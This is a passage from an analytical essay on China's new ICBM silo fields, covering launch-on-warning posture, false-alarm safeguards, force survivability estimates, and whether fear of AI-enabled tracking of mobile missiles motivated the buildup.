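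The salvo shows that crews can fire several missiles quickly, as launch on warning requires. It does not show that a warning from the satellites and radars triggered the launches, or that crews at the three fields could do the same with a hundred missiles. Rapid firing would also be useful in a first strike, or in retaliation by missiles that had survived one. The Pentagon writes only that China "probably made progress" on launch on warning in 2024 and will keep refining and practising it for the rest of the decade.

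According to a Chinese account of a November 2021 exercise, umpires told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered a "launch on the spot" before the missile hit. Kristensen and colleagues, who describe the exercise, caution that it is unclear from the account whether the battalion had nuclear or conventional missiles.

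They do not think the evidence proves a formal change of posture. China has long planned to arm its older missiles in a crisis and launch them before an enemy could destroy them, and it could be preparing to fire quickly without meaning to fire on warning. The sensors might also be meant for a future missile defence. More fundamentally, China probably keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, so it could launch most of its force on warning only after spending part of a crisis getting ready.

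Chinese accounts of the alert system are consistent with that. China told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 2026 that its forces normally keep a "moderate level of alert", and that the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, raises it when there is a nuclear threat. Outside analysts describe six stages, from everyday readiness to the formal launch order. Silo crews begin pre-launch work at the fifth stage. If an attack followed weeks of tension, as Kristensen and colleagues think most likely, China would have time to mount the warheads. A surprise attack in peacetime would probably catch most of the silos unarmed.

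China has said even less about the silos themselves. In July 2026 the Russian state broadcaster RT (2026) reported on a Chinese television documentary in which Cui Daohu, a Rocket Force engineer, said that the new missile positions could withstand attack and support a counterattack. That sounds more like retaliating after a strike than launching before it lands. But he did not name the missile, and according to RT his description points to silos for the DF-5, so he may not have been talking about the three desert fields.

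### False alarms and no first use

A country that launches its missiles on warning of an attack might be responding to a false alarm. The United States guards against this with a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two physically different kinds of sensor to each confirm an attack. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a rocket's exhaust and a radar detects the object itself, so something that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. China now has both kinds of sensor, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably lacks a firm requirement that both agree.

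Richter and Tom's evidence is indirect. A 2020 military textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*, treats rapid response as essential and contains very little about false alarms. A director at a Rocket Force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command. Chinese engineers have also worked on merging data from many sensors into a single assessment, sometimes with AI. Merging can make detection faster and more accurate, but an officer who sees only the combined assessment may not be able to tell whether two sensors agreed or the result rested on one. Richter and Tom accept that China could merge data and still require two sensors to agree, and that outsiders cannot judge this with high confidence.

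Chinese experts mostly describe technical safeguards. One group proposed comparing several scans before accepting that a target is real. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to filter them out. There is also some political discussion. In 2021 a writer in the PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, used two Cold War false alarms to argue against automated retaliation. In 1980 a faulty chip made American screens show signs of a Soviet attack, and in 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Xi and President Biden also affirmed that year that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of this is a published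 rule about how much evidence China needs before it launches.

Launch on warning is compatible with no first use as long as the warning is right. The enemy would have fired first, and its warheads would also land first, since China's missiles would still have about half an hour to fly. If China launched on a false alarm, it would break its pledge without intending to. The April 2026 statement adds some doubt, because it promises a counterstrike if the country "suffers a nuclear attack", which a strict reader could take to mean after a warhead has exploded.

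Conventional attacks are a harder case, because sensors cannot detect what kind of warhead a missile carries. Richter and Tom cite a Chinese expert who argued that nobody can tell a nuclear Tomahawk cruise missile from a conventional one in flight. They conclude that China wants to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft for air defence, and probably does not plan to launch nuclear weapons on such a warning. That lowers the risk of a mistaken nuclear launch, but it also means launch on warning would do little to protect the silos from a bomber that satellites and radars had missed. China might still use nuclear weapons after a conventional attack. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China reserves the right to do so if the attack is on its nuclear forces.

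### How much of the force would survive

If China did not launch on warning, few of its silo missiles would survive an American strike. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, simulates such a strike with submarine-launched nuclear warheads. The simulation builds on a model Wu Riqiang developed in 2020 and takes its figures for accuracy and silo hardness from earlier studies. On these assumptions, China should not expect any silo to survive today. In 2035 no more than two or three silo missiles would survive, even if China had filled the new fields with missiles that already carried their warheads. (A note to the chart instead assumes that only half the ICBMs would carry warheads in peacetime.) The 2035 result is close to the three survivors in the worked example above.

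For mobile launchers, the calculation uses Wu's estimates of how likely American surveillance is to find them, and assumes that the launchers would leave their garrisons for underground sites in a crisis. Very few would survive an attack in peacetime. More would survive on high alert, but if American surveillance keeps improving, a strike in the 2030s could leave at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads. This assumes that every mobile brigade China has or is developing gets its full set of launchers. Thirty warheads of 425 kilotons each could devastate American cities, though CSIS notes that advocates of missile defence want future systems to handle attacks of about that size.

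CSIS concludes that the silos may make a first strike harder to launch without adding much to China's ability to retaliate, unless China builds better early warning and a mature posture for launching under attack. CSIS counts three Chinese warning satellites, while the Pentagon says there are likely five, so CSIS may slightly understate China's progress on early warning.

CSIS also warns that a US attempt to exploit this advantage would be dangerous. If Washington held back half its deployed warheads for Russia, an attack on China would use up too many of the rest. Under the old treaty limit, half would be 775. Aiming two at each silo in the three fields would leave 135, and aiming two at each of the 48 DF-5 silos China is expected to have would leave 39 for mobile launchers, submarine bases, airfields and command posts. The silos might therefore be more useful for protecting the rest of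 China's force than for retaliating.

The United States could try to make up the shortfall with conventional cruise missiles, but it might already have used many of them in a war with China, and they lack the range to reach the silo fields. Aircraft and drones could wait over an area for a mobile launcher to appear only if the United States controlled the sky, and CSIS does not think it could count on doing so. The calculation also gives averages, and a president who ordered the attack might get a much worse result.

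China appears to be adding other defences around the silos. In May 2026 Torode and colleagues reported that satellite images showed more than 80 pads near the silos that mobile missile launchers and air-defence batteries might use. The images also showed bunkers, and sites that may serve communications, command and electronic warfare. Alexander Neill of the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, told them that the construction covered thousands of square kilometres of desert beyond the silo fields. The published pictures are from Xinjiang, which contains only one of the three fields, Hami.

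Analysts disagree about what some of these buildings are for. The pictures show large octagonal installations. Joseph Wen, a co-founder of the Taiwan Defense Studies Initiative, thinks at least one of them has little to do with nuclear weapons. In *中國內陸「外星人」基地？* (2026), published by the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, he described it as a logistics and living base inside a missile test range, shaped to cope with the extreme climate.

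If mobile launchers use the pads, China is not relying on silos alone to survive an attack. A pad is as easy to find as a silo and offers no protection, but a truck can move between pads much more easily than a missile can between silos. An attacker would have to track the trucks or hit every pad, as well as using 640 warheads on the silos. Air-defence batteries would help against cruise missiles and aircraft, which China's early warning is least likely to detect in time.

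## Did fear of AI-enabled attack play a part, and could it shape what comes next?

Fear of AI probably did not start China's nuclear expansion. Chinese writing that connects AI with the survival of nuclear forces dates mostly from 2018 onwards, at least two years after China's leaders probably decided how large the new force would be. Chinese experts had worried about American surveillance for much longer, and that fear may well have contributed to the expansion. AI could matter more for what China builds next.

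### What AI could add to an attack

An attacker does not need AI to find silos. AI could be much more useful against mobile launchers and submarines.

The United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in November 2025 that software could search this material much faster. Engineers could train it on pictures of the launchers China parades through Beijing. Software could also combine data from different sensors, so that a blurred radar image and a faint radio signal might together reveal a launcher when neither would alone. Horowitz (2026) adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that algorithms might merge data from drones and other sensors fast enough to follow launchers almost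 in real time.

The attacker still has to hit the launcher, which can keep driving while the weapon is on its way. Suppose a launcher drives off at 40 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction, and one nuclear warhead disables any launcher within four kilometres. The area the attacker must cover grows with the square of the time since the launcher was last seen.

| Time from last sighting to impact | Distance the launcher could have driven | Area to cover | Warheads needed, at least |
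|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 310 km² | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² | 25 |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 5,030 km² | 100 |
| 2.5 hours | 100 km | 31,400 km² | 625 |

The numbers would be lower in practice, because such heavy trucks need suitable roads. If AI cut the delay between sighting and launch from two hours to nothing, an attacker using ICBMs would need 25 warheads for each truck instead of 625. But AI cannot shorten the missile's half-hour flight, and 25 is still far more than the two warheads it might need to destroy a silo.

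Launchers can also disappear from view. Clouds block ordinary cameras. Radar works through cloud, but Li and Wu (2024) explain in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China* that radar designed to detect moving vehicles discards echoes from stationary objects. It therefore loses a launcher that stops. Other radars can image a parked launcher, but not one inside a tunnel.

Decoys also make mobile missiles hard to target. In 1991 the American-led coalition carried out about 1,500 air strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 43 days, and aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019) notes that the official survey of the air war could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of the targets seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers to the sensors.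 Software might distinguish real launchers from these better than a pilot could, but China would have good reason to keep its decoys out of the training data.

Israel did much better against Iran in 2025. CSIS reports that it combined intelligence, asymmetric operations and conventional forces, and significantly reduced Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles. Chinese planners will have noticed, but their launchers have far more territory to hide in, and American aircraft could not count on reaching them.

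### Why fear of AI might lead to silos

Since most of China's ICBMs were on mobile launchers in 2021, an American breakthrough in tracking them would have threatened most of the force at once. A government that no longer trusted concealment could build more missiles than its enemy had warheads to spare for, put them in hardened silos, or prepare to launch them before the enemy's warheads arrived. China seems to be doing all three. It would not have had to wait for AI tracking to work, because silos last for decades and planners in the late 2010s had to think about the surveillance of the 2040s.

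Paul Bracken made this connection before anyone had found the silo fields. American intelligence had forecast that China would double its nuclear forces within a decade, and in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute in September 2020, he suggested that this growth "may reflect" Beijing's understanding of how effective AI-directed searches had become. He also expected that building more missiles would be the most likely response to better tracking. That was a good prediction, but he supported his suggestion about Beijing's motive by noting that China was a leader in the same technologies, which is poor evidence of what its leaders feared.

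Bracken also observed that most nuclear states had moved to mobile missiles since the 1990s because precision weapons threatened fixed sites, whereas China has built more silos. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argued in 2017 that greater accuracy was making hardened targets easier to destroy while better sensors were making mobile ones easier to find. On that view, a country that moves its missiles from trucks to silos exchanges one danger for another. The exchange makes sense if there are enough silos to use up the attacker's warheads, or if China can launch before the warheads land. China has also kept its mobile launchers, so an attacker would face both kinds of target.

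### What Chinese experts feared, and when

In 1998 the United States began its first programme for satellites that track moving vehicles by radar. Li and Wu describe designs from around 2000 with about 20 satellites, each able to detect a large truck up to 2,800 kilometres away and follow it for more than ten minutes before the next satellite took over. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, assessed such a system against the DF-31 and concluded that the launchers might not survive a nuclear attack, given the size of the American arsenal, but he doubted that the satellites could track them persistently. The United States never deployed the system, though it has recently renewed the effort.

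None of this depended on AI. Even in 2024, Li and Wu mentioned AI only in connection with unmanned anti-submarine craft and in a closing list of other technologies to watch. Zhang Yan of China's National Defence University also warned in 2018 that conventional precision weapons could threaten nuclear forces because of improvements in guidance and information networks.

The one clear link between AI and silos comes from an August 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Saalman (2026) describes their argument in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Chen and Zhu wrote that AI's reconnaissance abilities had increased Chinese and Russian concern about American efforts to track mobile launchers. They thought AI could cause trouble just by making retaliation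 less credible, even if it didn't make a perfect first strike possible. But they considered the problem partly solvable, and gave the example of a country strengthening its missile silos to better withstand a first strike.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The United States starts work on radar satellites to track moving vehicles |
| 2007 | Li studies whether such satellites could follow DF-31 launchers |
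| 2015–16 | China's leaders probably decide the scale of the new force |
| July 2017 | China issues a national AI plan that covers security at nuclear power plants but not nuclear weapons |
| June 2018 | Reuters reports a secret Pentagon AI programme to find hidden nuclear missiles |
| August 2018 | Chen and Zhu connect AI with the tracking of mobile launchers |
| September 2019 | Kristensen describes new silos at Jilantai |
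| March 2020 | Work begins at Yumen |

Chen and Zhu wrote 19 months before construction began at Yumen, so the idea was available in Beijing while China could still have been deciding how many silos to build. Nothing shows that the people who made that decision had read the report or agreed with it. The passage is about making silos stronger, not building hundreds of new ones. Chen and Zhu were describing what any country might do, and they also suggested attacking or deceiving the enemy's sensors.

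Other Chinese experts who worried about surveillance recommended different remedies. Li and Wu argue that changing the size of either country's arsenal by half would barely change how many Chinese weapons survived, and that China must rely on other methods, such as hiding some of its weapons. This is close to an argument against the silos, although they considered a change of half and China has expanded its launchers by much more. Saalman also notes that Chinese academic work on AI and nuclear weapons draws on Western writing, so some of it may repeat an American debate without revealing what Chinese planners think.

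Many Chinese specialists did not know the silos were coming, so their silence about silos is not strong evidence against the AI explanation. But there is also little evidence for it. The older fear of surveillance gives the same reasons for wanting silos, and it fits the date of the decision to build them.

### The Chinese debate about AI

Chinese experts disagree about how dangerous AI-enabled attack would be, according to Alex Lewis Richter's 2025 review of their writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. A PLA Daily commentary warned on 20 July 2021 that drone swarms could get through several layers of air defence and destroy launchers, command systems and early-warning sensors. The result would be "unilaterally assured destruction", in which only one side could destroy the other. The commentary appeared three weeks after the Washington Post reported the Yumen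 silos, too late to be evidence of why China built them.

Analysts at China's National University of Defence Technology were more worried about cyberattacks. They argued that AI could find and exploit weaknesses in nuclear command systems so quickly that a government would have little time to work out who was responsible. A country that launches on warning would face the most pressure to use nuclear weapons, because it would have to decide within minutes whether a failing network meant an attack had begun. Other Chinese writers recommended adding backup links and laying out critical sites so that an enemy would find them harder to map.

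A 2020 article in The Journal of International Studies took the opposite view. According to the article, drones with conventional explosives cannot destroy a reinforced silo and have less range than ballistic missiles. They would also struggle to search mountain caves and other remote places for mobile launchers, or the oceans for submarines.

This gives China a better reason to want silos than tracking alone. A swarm that could destroy a truck could not break open a silo, so an attacker would probably have to use nuclear weapons, which is a much harder decision. But drones might be able to disable silos by destroying the antennas, power supplies or radars that crews need for a quick launch. Distance does not fully protect silos either, since Ukraine smuggled weapons deep into Russia in 2025 and used them against airfields.

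By 2025 the concern about AI had become explicit. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026) cites an article that Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao published that year in the Shanghai journal Global Review. They wrote that American AI-enabled surveillance could find Chinese launch sites on land and at sea and expose them to precision strikes, and that AI also improved American missile defence. The Jamestown review cites what appears to be the same article as predicting that China would respond by making its missiles more mobile and better at getting through defences. So Chinese experts who named AI as the threat did not necessarily see silos as the answer.

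### AI in early warning

Chinese experts also want to use AI for early warning. An early-warning system produces more data than commanders can absorb in the few minutes available. According to the Jamestown review, some experts think AI could screen the data, separate real warnings from false ones and even suggest responses. If this worked, leaders would have more time to decide, and launch on warning would be less dangerous.

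Nobody has a large collection of real nuclear attacks on which to train such a system. Horowitz points out that engineers would have to use simulated data, which makes errors more likely. Chinese writers raise the same problem and add that an enemy could deliberately show or hide activity to mislead the software. An officer who trusted the software too much might accept a false alarm that an experienced person would have questioned.

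Saalman's survey, which relies heavily on technical, media and industry reports, lists radars and early-warning aircraft among the Chinese systems that use AI for situational awareness and decision-making. This does not show that AI helps to decide whether a nuclear attack is under way. China's November 2025 white paper promised only human control over "relevant weapons systems", which is vaguer than Xi's 2024 statement with Biden about nuclear weapons. Either promise would still allow AI to determine what the person making the decision sees.

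Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI when they are confident that they could retaliate. The silos could reduce China's need for automation if their number makes its leaders feel secure, or increase it if the leaders believe that the silos are useful only when crews launch within minutes.

### Could AI make a disarming strike possible?

Lieber and Press thought in 2017 that a new era of counterforce had begun. A year later, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND held workshops with nuclear and AI specialists and concluded that AI could weaken nuclear stability by 2040. They thought governments' beliefs about AI would matter at least as much as its actual capabilities. Loss argued in 2019 that AI would improve tracking only marginally and could never give an attacker certainty. But leaders who believed an enemy was about to fire might attack with much less than certainty.

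Winter-Levy and Lalwani argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that deterrence will probably survive. An attacker would have to destroy silos, trucks and submarines almost simultaneously, and could never rehearse the whole operation. The defender has cheap ways to add doubt, such as netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster trucks. They consider cyberattack on command systems the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and the hardest to assess. Lalwani accepts that very rapid progress in AI could change the conclusion, because the defender might not have time to respond.

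Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive until now, and that AI could change this by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender can't afford to keep up with the other side's missiles. It could if AI-assisted engineering cut the interceptor's price to $100,000. The country leading in AI could then afford thousands of interceptors and enough radar satellites to watch missile trucks and submarines constantly. It could also build missiles accurate enough to destroy silos with very small warheads, which would kill far fewer people and make the attack easier to order.

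Pimpale's own figures suggest that the tenfold saving would be difficult. At two American launch companies, research, sales and administration account for about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper production and components. Pimpale thinks this is possible, because much of a component's price also covers engineering and testing.

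Time is another difficulty. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that the attacker would need two to five years to prepare after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, and that the United States now leads China by about seven months. Unless that lead grew a lot, China would have comparable AI long before the satellites and interceptors were ready.

But China might not be able to build enough in that time to protect itself. More than five years after work began on the three fields, many of the silos still seem to be empty. Pimpale accepts that more silos would help in the short term, but the attacker could eventually overcome them if each extra weapon cost it less than each extra silo cost China.

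The longer essay also helps explain why silos appeal in peacetime. China normally keeps its mobile launchers in garrisons, where a truck is about as easy to find as a silo and much easier to destroy. AI tracking matters only once a crisis has begun and the trucks have left their garrisons.

Horowitz thinks optimists and pessimists could both be right at different times. Governments tend to overrate a new technology early on and underrate it later, and there is not yet enough evidence to tell how AI will affect nuclear forces. The early, exaggerated expectations may matter more for predicting what China will do, because a Chinese leader who believed American AI could find every launcher would want to respond even if the belief was wrong.

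### What China's next choices could reveal

The clearest sign of AI-related fear would be measures that fool software but not a human analyst, such as camouflage patterns or false signals that make a recognition program misidentify a launcher. Chen and Zhu suggested a similar approach using adversarial networks, an AI technique that can produce convincing false data.

If China built many more ordinary decoys and tunnels, or regularly sent launchers out of their garrisons in peacetime, that would suggest it was losing confidence in concealment. It would not show that AI was the reason, since radar satellites alone could justify the same precautions. The connection to AI would be more convincing if China dispersed its launchers soon after the United States deployed a new AI tracking system. The launch pads that appeared near the silos in 2026 could support such dispersal, but nobody has established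 that mobile nuclear missiles will use them.

Backup command links that run on separate software, or on none, would fit the Chinese warnings about AI-enabled cyberattack. Burying cables and command posts more deeply would be weaker evidence of that fear, because it also protects them against ordinary bombs. Building more missile submarines would be weak evidence too. They would reduce China's dependence on trucks, but Chinese experts worry that AI could also help find submarines, and a country seeking great-power status would build them anyway.

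More silos, warheads and warning satellites would be consistent with almost every explanation of the buildup, including fear of missile defence and a wish to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. The same is true of a new launcher at Jilantai, which the China Aerospace Studies Institute reported in 2026. It is fixed in place and appears able to fire several missiles, so it would add firepower without making China's forces harder to find.
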